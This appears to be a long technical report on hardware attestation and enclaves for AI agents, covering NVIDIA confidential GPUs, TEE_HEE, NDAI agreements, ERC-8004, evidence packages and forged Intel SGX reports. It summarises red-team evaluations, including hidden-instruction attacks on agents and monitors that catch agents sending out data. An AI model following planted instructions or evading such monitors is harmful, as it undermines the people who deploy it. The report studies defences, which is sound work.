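1. NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each graphics processor during manufacture and certifies its public half. When the device starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware. It then derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and the firmware's measurements.

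2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the graphics processor. The two sides use it to derive keys for their later traffic. Data cross through memory that the host can see, so the sender first encrypts or signs them.

3. Software in the virtual machine obtains a signed report with 64 measurements from the graphics processor. It follows the certificates back to NVIDIA's root, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

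4. If everything matches, the user can allow the graphics processor to start work.

A customer who sees only the main processor's report can rely on the graphics processor because the software measured in that report carried out these checks. Trust in the graphics processor therefore depends on the main processor. Gu and colleagues stress that NVIDIA's system can't operate without a confidential virtual machine, and that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the graphics processor's protection. Researchers exploited this dependence in 2025 with keys extracted over the memory bus.

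Gu and colleagues also found smaller gaps. The contents of commands to the graphics processor are encrypted, but much of the bookkeeping data is not, so a host might reorder, repeat or drop commands. The host could also still read non-zero values from 1,042 control registers, most of which have no public documentation. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Speed is no longer much of an objection. On one H100 running a small Llama model, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of throughput with one request at a time and 3% with 64. The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts traffic between graphics processors, so larger models can run across several of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1 to 3% in well-configured systems. Poorly configured software lost 30 to 40%, mainly because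 it sends many small commands to the graphics processor and each takes at least 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, assumed the system was secure and didn't measure how long attestation takes.

### Working prototypes

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) connects an answer to a model that has passed a particular test. An auditor and the model's developer each load their encrypted material into an enclave, so neither has to show it to the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes a report containing the result and hashes of the weights, test code and test data. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave runs only if the weights match the published hash. It then returns a report that covers the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

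The prototype ran in Nitro Enclaves, without a graphics processor. Using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits, it produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but their own prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure fits the same model running on an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect a version with confidential graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times.

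Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, did use a graphics processor, pairing Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. For a single answer, their report covers:

h(question), h(model), h(tokenizer), h(answer), graphics processor's attestation

Here h is a cryptographic hash, and the tokenizer turns text into tokens. This is close to what the wholesaler would need to identify the model that wrote an order.

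Nearly all the extra time goes into hashing the weights. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this took about 27 seconds, while producing the attestation took less than one. A job with one prompt therefore took 43 seconds instead of 15. In a session of 50 prompts, the system hashed the weights only once, and the whole session took 13% longer. For two smaller models, it took 4% and 7% longer. (Chantasantitam and colleagues report slightly lower percentages because they divide the extra time by the new total.) If an agent ran all day on the same weights, hashing them would add very little to its total running time.

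The same system can produce evidence of how a model was trained. The host controls the disk that holds the training data, so a hash taken at the start might not match what the training program later reads. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record, together with its position in the dataset, when the program uses it, and multiply the results modulo a large prime. The product is the same even though the program reads the records in random order, but a changed or swapped record gives a different product. The method added 1.4% to the running time when they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A customer could combine such reports to learn that an answer came from a model fine-tuned on a particular dataset.

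A formal verification tool also confirmed that a host can't forge or replay a report under the protocol's assumptions. The analysis assumes, among other things, that the signing key never leaves Intel's enclave and that nobody physically attacks the hardware, such as by placing an interposer on the memory bus.

### How mature the technology is

Forough and colleagues surveyed this field and judged that several of the hardware components "appear mature enough for targeted deployments", but they found no broadly established framework that combines the components into a complete system for agents. They cite an industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. Those figures cover all uses of confidential computing, not just agents.

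The evidence is strongest for running a model privately and with the expected code, and much weaker for an agent's long-term memory and for chains of agents that delegate to one another. Three of the seven systems that Forough and colleagues compare in detail protect only a model answering requests. Omega, one of the more complete systems, combines AMD SEV-SNP with an H100 and checks each tool call against a policy before allowing it. None of the seven fully ensures that evidence is recent or fully prevents leaks through side channels such as timing.

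In the plywood order, then, the wholesaler could get good evidence of the spending limit today, and of the model if the furniture maker ran it on suitable hardware. The wholesaler would find it harder to get evidence about a second agent that the first one hired, or about the notes from past dealings that shaped the order. Forough and colleagues also assume that the chip's measurement and attestation mechanisms work as specified, so a stolen attestation key would undermine even the parts they consider mature.

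## Agents that hold their own keys and make binding commitments

A valid report on one order doesn't stop the furniture maker from taking over the agent afterwards. Anyone who can log in to the agent's accounts can post, pay or cancel in its name. In October 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, a research group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, tried to build an agent, TEE_HEE, whose makers could not log in to its accounts. It ran in an Intel TDX enclave, posted on Twitter (now X) and had a wallet, a key pair that controls money on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together).

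### How TEE_HEE took over its accounts

Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* presents the experiment as an answer to chatbots such as Truth Terminal, whose operator copied its messages onto Twitter by hand. Followers of such an account can't tell which posts come from the AI. Nobody could check a developer's promise to forget the account's password.

The wallet was the easy part, because the program created the private key inside the enclave and never sent it out. The Twitter account was harder. It had belonged to a person, and Twitter offers several ways back into an account. The program took it over like this:

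1. It asked the developers for the address and password of an email account at cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. It checked that this account had none, then replaced the password with one it had generated itself.

2. It logged in to Twitter through a browser inside the enclave, set another new password, and changed the account's email address to the one from step 1.

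3. It removed the linked phone number and all connected apps, and logged out every open session. Any of these could have let the developers back in.

4. It obtained an access token for reading and posting, and began to tweet every thirty minutes.

Right after the password change, the program requested an attestation report and put the Twitter account's name in the field that software can fill in. The report therefore tied the account to a particular measurement.

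An outsider still had to connect the measurement to the published code. *truth of AI Agent*, by Phala, the company behind the framework that TEE_HEE ran on, describes the checks and some of their gaps. Nobody could yet rebuild the operating system image bit for bit from its source, so a checker had to inspect the finished image. The measured configuration file also contained API keys, so the developers couldn't publish it. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the hidden file named the right program. The proof didn't cover the file's other settings. In the report that Phala decoded, two of the three registers that should identify the system's kernel and start-up files contain only zeros. Phala doesn't explain this, and a checker would have needed other measurements to establish what had booted.

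### What stayed outside the enclave

TEE_HEE's answers came from a model accessed through OpenRouter, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Twitter could suspend the agent's account or reset its password regardless of what the enclave did. The agent also ran on a single machine, which the developers could unplug.

The developers planned to take the account back. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials to a log, so that a person could recover the account or hand it to another agent.

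Thirty-four minutes after the developers announced the agent, somebody launched a cryptocurrency called $TEE. According to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024), its market value approached $50 million within six hours and then fell to $20 million, leaving some buyers with losses. The agent's profile denied any connection to a token, and Phala wrote that the attestation data made this easy to verify. That claim is too strong, because an attestation report can show that the agent's code doesn't issue tokens but not what its developers or their friends buy from another computer. ChainCatcher cites a Twitter user who found that the first address to send the agent money had also bought $TEE early, and attestation can't identify the owner of that address.

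### From custody to commitment

TEE_HEE did little more than tweet, but the same kind of key custody lets a program make a promise that its owner can't break. *Liquefaction* (2024) uses the term "key encumbrance" for this arrangement, in which a program controls the key and the person who would normally own it has no direct access.

Suppose the furniture maker moves £5,000 into a wallet whose key exists only inside the plywood agent's enclave. The code pays the wholesaler when the carrier confirms delivery, and returns the money if nothing arrives within thirty days. The wholesaler can read the code, check that the enclave's measurement matches it, and ship the plywood knowing that the furniture maker can no longer spend the money on something else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, suggests that agents particularly need such arrangements. An agent can promise something in ordinary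 words, but it is less responsive than a person to lawsuits or a damaged reputation.

A smart contract, a program that a blockchain's computers run jointly, can also hold money under fixed rules without an enclave. It would probably be enough for a simple plywood payment. But its data are normally public, so it can't keep a Twitter password or the highest price the furniture maker will pay secret, and it can't practically run a large AI model. For this reason, a developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) called enclaves the only workable solution for agents.

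Besides the payment rule, the wholesaler has to check who can change the agent's code and when the wallet will be released to its owner. Another of their interviewees described a system in which one key holder, several key holders or a vote can authorise changes to an agent's code. If the furniture maker holds the only update key, it can install a version that pays the money back to itself. A wallet released to its owner after seven days, on TEE_HEE's schedule, couldn't back a promise to pay in thirty days.

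The furniture maker could still turn the machine off, which would keep the money from both of them. An accidental crash or power cut could lock up the £5,000 permanently, because a TDX virtual machine doesn't by itself keep a key across a restart. *Loose SEAL* lists some remedies, such as storing the key in a TPM or recovering it from a group of replica machines, and proposes a helper enclave in SGX on the same processor.

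Commercial key services use enclaves for the more modest purpose of limiting what an agent can sign. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes one called Turnkey, which keeps the signing key away from the agent and checks each transaction against rules such as approved recipients and maximum amounts. This protects the furniture maker from its own agent, but it protects the wholesaler only if the furniture maker can't loosen the rules.

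Encumbrance also helps cheats. *Liquefaction* gives the example of a briber who rents somebody's voting key and can be sure the owner won't use it to override the purchased vote. One proposed defence is to make voters prove that they know their key outright, with no program restricting its use.

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who had worked on such agents and analysed ten public talks. One interviewee said that people trust these agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans", so nobody can suddenly sell off the assets. But this arrangement also keeps people from correcting an agent that makes mistakes or follows a planted instruction. Hu and colleagues recommend flexible fail-safes, but every fail-safe gives somebody a way to interfere. The wholesaler would worry much less about a fail-safe that freezes the wallet than about one that returns the money to the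 furniture maker.

### Showing an invention without giving it away

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of commitment to an old problem in economics. A buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it.

Suppose the furniture maker has found a way to press offcuts into strong board. The idea is worth £100,000 if the wholesaler invests in it, but the furniture maker could earn only £40,000 from it on its own. If the furniture maker explains the idea, the wholesaler can use it without paying. The furniture maker expects this and keeps quiet, so it earns £40,000, the wholesaler earns nothing, and £60,000 of possible value is lost.

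Under the NDAI proposal, each side would put an agent into a shared enclave:

1. The furniture maker gives its agent a full description of the invention. The wholesaler gives its agent a budget.

2. The wholesaler's agent inspects the invention, and the two agents bargain over the price.

3. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the wholesaler and the payment to the furniture maker.

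4. If either refuses or time runs out, the enclave deletes the whole session, including everything the wholesaler's agent learned.

Stephenson and colleagues use a standard model of bargaining, in which the two sides settle on the price P that maximises the product of their gains:

(P − 40,000) × (100,000 − P)

The product is largest at P = £70,000, where each side gains £30,000 compared with no deal. In general, if the inventor could earn a share α of the value V without a deal, the price is (1 + α)/2 × V.

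Real agents will misjudge prices. In the model, the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low and the buyer's budget limits overpayment. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that both sides still benefit at surprisingly high error levels, though the limit depends on the seller's share. In their example, ideas are worth up to 100 and the seller receives 60% of the value. The buyer comes out ahead on average until errors reach 60 in either direction. With the furniture maker's 70%, by the same calculation, the buyer loses money on average once errors exceed about 36.

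They also work out how valuable a secret an enclave can protect from the company that runs it. With one enclave, the company has no reason to steal a secret worth V as long as

(1 − p) × V ≤ p × C

where p is the chance of getting caught and C is the penalty. They assume p = 0.5%. At that rate, protecting the £100,000 invention would take a penalty of about £20 million. Their own headline estimate is far more generous, at about $1 billion. It assumes that the parties split the secret among five cloud providers, that any three would have to collude to steal it, and that a provider caught stealing would lose $7.5 billion. A large cloud company might fit those assumptions, but a wholesaler running the enclave on its own server wouldn't.

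### Do agents act on the evidence?

The bargaining model assumes that an inventor's agent will disclose everything once it is in a secure enclave. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models. Each model played the inventor's agent and answered a buyer's questions about ten inventions. Another model scored how much the agent disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

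| What the model learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation check. A passed check hardly changed the average because some models disclosed more and others less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The attestation results were simulated and the models never ran in an enclave, so the test measures how they respond to claims about security. Newer models may respond differently.

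The second row is the most worrying for an inventor because an unsupported sentence in the prompt raised disclosure by almost half. A dishonest host might therefore not need to forge a report. The furniture maker could avoid this by having ordinary code check the report before the model receives the secret.

### A public register of agents

A seller that meets an unknown agent first has to find out what evidence the agent can offer. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard way to publish this on Ethereum. The August 2025 draft sets out three registries, and a later version (Ethereum, *erc 8004*) develops them further.

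The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that lists its name, contact addresses and, optionally, its wallet. In the later version, the agent's entry is the kind of token used for digital collectibles, and whoever owns the token owns the agent. Registration needs no special hardware, so a banned buyer can register again for little more than a transaction fee, or buy an agent that already has a good reputation.

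The reputation registry collects scores from 0 to 100. In the later version, an agent has to authorise a customer before they can leave a score. This reduces spam but also gives the agent some control over who rates it. According to the document, Sybil attacks can still inflate a fake agent's reputation.

The validation registry is where enclave reports come in. An agent's owner or operator asks a chosen validator to check a piece of work, and the validator records a result from 0 to 100. The standard leaves the method open:

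- Other computers can repeat the job, with money at stake. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one developer describes a system in which a worker puts down a deposit and anyone can dispute the result for a set period. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, and the loser forfeits the deposit. This suits jobs that always give the same output, which language models often don't.

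- The agent can supply a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced the output, which needs no enclave.

- The agent can supply an enclave report. In the 2025 draft, a smart contract checks the report and records the result.

De Rossi and colleagues want checks to be stronger when more value is at risk, so a medical diagnosis would need a stronger check than a pizza order. But an agent can leave its list of supported methods empty. Other agents can then use the registry to find it but not to decide whether to trust it. A critic in the same thread, *ERC-8004*, objected to the standard's title, "Trustless Agents", and called the standard "fundamentally a registry for service endpoints", which is a fair description of an entry with no validation.

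RNWY's *ERC-8004*, from a company that offers its own registration service, reports that more than 24,000 agents registered in the first week on Ethereum's main network. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.2.5*, the documentation for a software kit, lists 18 network deployments. Registration is cheap and proves little, so these numbers are weak evidence of real use. They also don't show how many agents have ever supplied an enclave report.

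### Payments need only a signature

ERC-8004 leaves payments to other protocols, and the best-known ones didn't require enclaves when they launched in 2025. In Google's AP2, signed mandates record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its web requests, and merchants check the signatures against registered keys. In x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the payer signs a payment authorisation that the seller can check before delivering.

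A signature doesn't show which program used the key. A seller may not care if the payment is small and clears before delivery. The program's identity matters more to a wholesaler that ships on credit and relies on the agent's code to pay later.

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a stricter system. A smart contract holds the agent's money and can reject any transaction that lacks a valid attestation report for approved code. The enclave is still optional, and an agent without one can keep its key in another secure module or a software vault.

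### If the host breaks the enclave

A host that can read an enclave's memory does different damage from one that can forge reports:

| System | If the host can read secrets | If the host can forge reports |
|---|---|---|
| TEE_HEE | The host can post as the agent and spend its money | Developers can claim to have given up an account that they still control |
| Plywood payment held in an enclave | The furniture maker can take back the £5,000 | The furniture maker can show the wholesaler a wallet whose key it has had all along |
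| NDAI | The wholesaler learns the invention without paying | The furniture maker sends its invention to a fake enclave |
| ERC-8004 | A thief can sign as the agent, though the public entries remain | A validator approves work that no enclave did |
| AP2, Trusted Agent Protocol and x402 | A thief can use any agent key kept there, within whatever limits apply | Nothing, unless a seller has added its own attestation check |

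Attackers can also use forged reports to steal secrets, because many systems send secrets to any machine with a valid report. In 2025, researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged report and received its secret seed, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. An attacker could use the same method to steal the wallet key of an agent that recovers it from replica machines, if the replicas accept a forged report.

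The victim's chances of noticing also vary. If the furniture maker takes back the £5,000, the transfer appears on a public ledger. If the wholesaler copies the invention and then refuses the deal, the furniture maker sees only what looks like an ordinary failed negotiation, and the enclave is supposed to delete the records that might have revealed the copying.

Some designs would rely on the same hardware for much more. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes an economy of agents in which enclaves isolate the agents' work and hardware-held keys back both their identities and their audit trails. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose token would coordinate that economy. A host in that economy that could forge attestation reports might run the wrong software under a false identity and also sign the records that an investigator would later rely on.

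## Signed records for holding someone to account

Attestation mainly strengthens the record of what an agent did. To hold someone to account, the injured party also needs evidence that someone authorised the action, a person or company responsible for it, and a court or arbitrator that can order a remedy.

Suppose the furniture maker also lets its agent buy machinery. On 3 March, the agent orders a $40,000 panel saw from a dealer in Ohio, with payment due in thirty days. The agent runs in an enclave on a machine rented from a cloud company, which is the host. The dealer ships the saw, and in April the furniture maker refuses to pay.

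### Who authorised the agent

The dealer can't sue the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding" for this problem. Somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. The link could help the dealer seek compensation and serve as evidence that the agent made a contract on the company's behalf. The identity needn't be public, because an intermediary could hold it and disclose it only for legal action. Chan and colleagues warn that such records could leak, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

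South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a format for this link. It extends the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, and uses three signed files:

- an identity token for the user, from the service where the user logs in
- an identity token for the agent, which may also describe its abilities and limitations
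- a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires or how to check whether the user has revoked it

The furniture maker's director could sign a delegation token that names the agent's public key, covers machinery up to $45,000 and expires on 31 March. South and colleagues recommend machine-readable limits because a language model may misinterpret a vague instruction or follow a planted one. A model can draft these limits from plain English, but the user should review them.

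Somebody also has to apply the limits, and the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) leaves this to the services that receive an agent's requests. But no single dealer can see what other copies of the agent are buying elsewhere. Under the protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026), a central system would first reserve the money against a total limit and then issue a single-use credential.

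*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes proposals like these as binding an agent to its user or deployer "at the technical layer". A court still has to decide whether the furniture maker owes the money. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. The court would probably apply ordinary contract law and ask whether the furniture maker had given the agent this authority, or had led the dealer to believe it had. The director's signed token would be good evidence on both points.

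The signed record would be weaker evidence if the agent could use the director's login. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly share their credentials with agents, which makes it hard to tell later who did what. Asking a person to approve each action may not help, because people who get too many requests click "allow" by reflex.

NIST is considering a project on these problems. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs, how to trace their actions back to human authorisation, and whether to tie their identities to particular hardware. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. But the project would begin with agents inside a company and leave out those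 from untrusted outsiders, which are the kind the dealer faces.

### Action evidence packages

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes a record called an action evidence package. For the saw, it would contain a purchase identifier, the director's authorisation, the dealer's quote, the agent's use of tools and the final order. A similar specification, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), also requires records of actions the system refused and the name of anyone who approved an exception.

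The software that runs the agent signs the package with its own key and links the entries so that later tampering can be detected. As with a signed order, the signature doesn't show which program used the key. If the host had swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, the package could still look normal.

Sokolov therefore adds evidence from a chip, following RATS, the attestation architecture in RFC 9334:

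1. The agent places the order, and its software records the outcome in the package.

2. A verifier supplies a nonce. The software combines it with a hash of the outcome.

3. The machine's TPM signs the combined value with its attestation key, along with its measurements of the software and, ideally, of the model.

4. The verifier makes the usual checks, and the package keeps a reference to the result.

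An auditor then gets two separate verdicts. The action is authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the machine is attested, contested (its measurements don't match) or expired (its evidence is out of date). Sokolov is most interested in authorised actions on contested machines, which were not in the state their operators claimed.

Sokolov tested the design on a software imitation of a TPM. The check marked a good report as attested, one with a changed model measurement as contested, and an old report replayed against a new nonce as expired. It rejected a forged outcome attached to a valid report. These four cases confirm that the parts work together, but not that they would do so on real hardware. The model measurement was a placeholder rather than a hash of an actual model, and the package was synthetic and always authorised.

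Even on real hardware, the TPM would sign after the outcome existed, so the report would connect the outcome only with the machine's state at the time of signing. To conclude that the measured software produced the order, the dealer would also need to know that it never requests signatures for outcomes it didn't produce. An investigator can't necessarily check this by rerunning the model, because most models choose their words partly at random.

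### Checking the setup and watching the behaviour

Two systems from November 2026 use the word "attestation" for checks that don't involve a security chip.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a way for organisations to check one another's agents. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents, and partners exchange the public keys that verify them. Before an agent handles a request, ATI checks the sender's certificate and compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions. It then applies a few fixed rules whenever the agent reads or writes data.

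Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations and ran the attacks on two of them. They tried 14 attacks on agents built with five language models, normally 75 times each, and had a panel of models judge whether each attempt had been stopped. The table gives some of the results.

| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Changing its system prompt | 27% | 100% |
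| Resubmitting a processed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| Hiding instructions in data | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| Average of all 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The agents completed normal tasks about as often as before (92% compared with 91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request. The 84% average depends on the choice of attacks, so an organisation that mostly faced hidden instructions would do much worse.

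The perfect score against model swapping is also limited evidence. In the simulation, ATI compared values inside one process and didn't measure the host, so the result shows only that the comparison works when nobody lies about which model is running. Nguyen and Husain separately released a version that uses signed reports, but the agent's own host generates those reports, and they acknowledge that this version can't detect a host that falsifies them.

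ATI also keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But someone could delete the most recent entries unnoticed, and anyone who stole the organisation's signing key could write a different log that passes every check.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that many research groups share. AEGIS checks what an agent does rather than how it is set up. A profile of the authorised job lists the files, network addresses and tools that the agent may use and how much data it may send. A monitor on each machine records the agent's actions and signs a summary every second. A central verifier compares the summaries with the profile and can slow the job down, suspend it or end it.

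AEGIS detected each of four kinds of attack in all three trials, typically after about 500 milliseconds. That delay mostly reflects the one-second interval, because the attacks began halfway through it. The agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if it were random, the result would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%.

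AEGIS could catch a purchasing agent that began sending the furniture maker's accounts to a stranger. It would probably not flag the purchase of an unwanted saw, because the order would go to an approved dealer through an approved tool, and the profiles don't cover prices. Li and colleagues also assume that the operating system's kernel and the monitor can be trusted. A host that controlled both could sign a false summary showing perfect behaviour.

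### What a valid report settles

Suppose the dealer has the director's delegation token, the signed order, and an attestation report that covers the order and the agent's public key. The table shows how well this evidence would rebut the furniture maker's possible excuses, first if the chip is sound and then if it turns out that the host could have forged reports in March.

| The furniture maker's excuse | With a sound chip | If the host could have forged reports |
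|---|---|---|
| "Our agent never ordered it" | Refuted | Open again |
| "Someone had changed the agent's software" | Refuted | Open again |
| "We never authorised a purchase this large" | Refuted by the delegation token | Still refuted |
| "A planted instruction fooled the agent" | Not settled | Not settled |
| "The saw arrived broken" | Not settled | Not settled |

The third excuse fails either way because the director signed the token with a personal key that was never on the cloud machine. But the token authorises whoever holds the agent's key. The furniture maker accepted that key because a report indicated that its private half existed only inside the enclave. If the host forged that report, it may have held the private half all along and could itself have ordered the saw.

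Ordinary evidence may still decide the case. If the saw is running in the furniture maker's workshop, the arbitrator will hardly care about the report. If it went to a warehouse the furniture maker has never heard of, the claim that the host was dishonest becomes much more plausible.

### Why honest records lose value too

The arbitrator can treat the report as evidence that changes the odds that the order is genuine:

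new odds = old odds × (chance of a valid report if the order is genuine ÷ chance of a valid report if it is fake)

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds start out even and a genuine order always comes with a valid report. If only one impostor in 10,000 could produce one, the odds rise to 10,000 to 1 in the dealer's favour. If one in four could, they rise only to 4 to 1, an 80% chance that the order is genuine. The dealer might still win a civil case at 80%, though a little evidence on the other side could change the result.

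A good forgery passes the same checks as a genuine report, so the arbitrator has to give less weight to every report from the affected machines, including those from honest hosts. Buyers who regret a purchase can then blame the host for an order that their agent really placed. If arbitrators reject all such reports, dealers lose money on genuine orders, but if they accept them all, companies have to pay for things they never bought.

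The parties could agree in advance who bears this loss. It seems fairer to me for the furniture maker to bear it than the dealer, since the furniture maker chose the host and may be able to recover the money from the host. But a small company might then be unwilling to let an agent spend $40,000.

### What outside records can rescue

The vendor can renew the chip's keys after a flaw, but that only protects later reports. To defend earlier reports, the dealer needs evidence that didn't come from the host.

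*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt with its own key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log. Independent witnesses sign the state of the log, which prevents the log's operator from quietly rewriting it. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

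The log also records when each receipt arrived. If a service announces that its key is no longer safe, owners reject receipts that reached the log after the announced cut-off and keep the earlier ones. They rely on the log's time because a thief with the key could write any date in a receipt. Owners still accept forgeries that reached the log between the theft and the cut-off.

Figuera designed this rule for services' keys, but the dealer could apply a similar one to attestation reports by logging a hash of each report on arrival. Suppose researchers publish an attack on the chip on 1 October. A report dated 3 March that first turns up in October is nearly worthless. If its hash was logged on 3 March, a forger would have needed a working attack almost seven months before publication. That rules out anyone who learned of the attack from the researchers, but not a government or criminal group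 that found it earlier. A design flaw may have been in the chip since it left the factory, so there may be no date before which every report is safe from forgery.

The same approach would fix part of ATI's problem with logs. Nguyen and Husain suggest, for example, anchoring the log externally. If the furniture maker sent the latest hash to an outsider every evening, it couldn't later rewrite or delete the entries up to that point.

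Receipts from other companies would also help. If two competing dealers had logged the agent's requests for quotes on 3 March, the dealer in Ohio would have good evidence that it didn't invent the order. But a host that held the agent's key could have requested those quotes too. Receipts can show what someone did with the key and when, but not which software did it.

Signed records also have gaps. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a log's operator could return only ten of twenty receipts. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026.

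For a purchase this large, the simplest protection is for the director to approve the exact order. Google's AP2 can support this because it uses a hash to tie a user's signed authorisation to a transaction's contents, as *Provable Authority* describes. If the director had signed the saw order on a phone, the dealer could prove, without relying on the cloud machine, that the furniture maker had agreed to it. This is practical for a few large purchases a year. If the agent asked for a signature on every plywood order, the director would probably soon start approving them without looking.

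## Stolen SGX keys and the Secret Network, 2018 to 2022

Forged attestation reports are a practical problem for arbitrators. In 2018 and again in 2020, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel SGX machines using only software, and Intel's service accepted the reports they forged. In 2022, researchers recovered the master secret of the Secret Network blockchain through a flaw that had been public for almost two months. Intel had a fix for each flaw, but the fixes reached machines slowly, and many relying parties couldn't practically reject the machines that didn't have them yet.

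### Foreshadow

Two teams independently discovered the Foreshadow attack and reported it to Intel in January 2018. It became public that August. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that software alone could read an enclave's secrets, even if the enclave's own code had no mistakes. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that an ordinary program without special privileges could be enough, such as one belonging to another customer on the same cloud machine. Control of the operating system made success more likely.

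The researchers extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave, which signs reports for all the other enclaves. They used the key to sign counterfeit reports, and Intel's attestation service approved them.

Anyone with such a key can put any measurement in a report. The furniture maker could have run an agent with no spending limit, on a computer with no enclave, and still shown the wholesaler a valid report for the published code, which has a £5,000 limit. Van Bulck and colleagues also give the example of a user who sends a cryptocurrency key to an attacker, believing it is going to an enclave-protected wallet.

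The researchers' website, *Foreshadow*, adds that the attack leaves no traces in typical logs, so in a dispute like the one over the panel saw, the host's logs wouldn't show whether someone had stolen the key.

Intel's fix combined operating system and hypervisor changes with new microcode, the updatable code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. Intel also revoked the extracted keys. The 2018 paper described Foreshadow as an implementation bug that did not undermine SGX's design. Anjuna, which sells tools for SGX, quotes this passage as a "silver lining". That view was reasonable for a single bug, but it became less reassuring as researchers kept finding new ones.

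### Why one stolen key could pose as many machines

An ordinary signature identifies the key that made it. Intel built SGX into home computers, so ordinary signatures would have let every service that checked a report recognise the same laptop. Its early attestation scheme avoided this with group signatures. *Enhanced Privacy ID*, a description of the scheme, which is usually shortened to EPID, gives the chip maker the role of issuer. The issuer creates a group and gives each chip in it a different private key, but all of those keys match one public key:

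Verify(group's public key, report, signature) = valid, if any chip in the group signed the report

The relying party learns that a genuine chip signed the report, but not which one. In the scheme's "unlinkable" mode, the relying party also can't tell whether two reports came from the same chip.

This protects thieves as well as honest laptop owners. With one stolen key, a thief could run a thousand fake enclaves, and a seller couldn't tell them from a thousand separate machines. A copied TPM key, by contrast, would give a thief no extra identities in Drake's registry. Intel could revoke an EPID key once it knew about the theft, but it might have no reason to investigate if the thief used the key quietly.

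Intel's later scheme, DCAP, gives up some of this privacy. Each machine has its own Provisioning Certification Key, which vouches for the key that signs its reports. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel signs this certification key to make remote attestation possible and can revoke it if someone compromises it. This makes large-scale fraud much easier to spot, because a seller who compares certificates across customers can see that a thousand reports come from one machine and block it. Comparing certificates doesn't help against a furniture maker who steals the key from its own server and uses it for one fake agent, because the certificate is genuine and the number of machines looks right.

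### SGAxe

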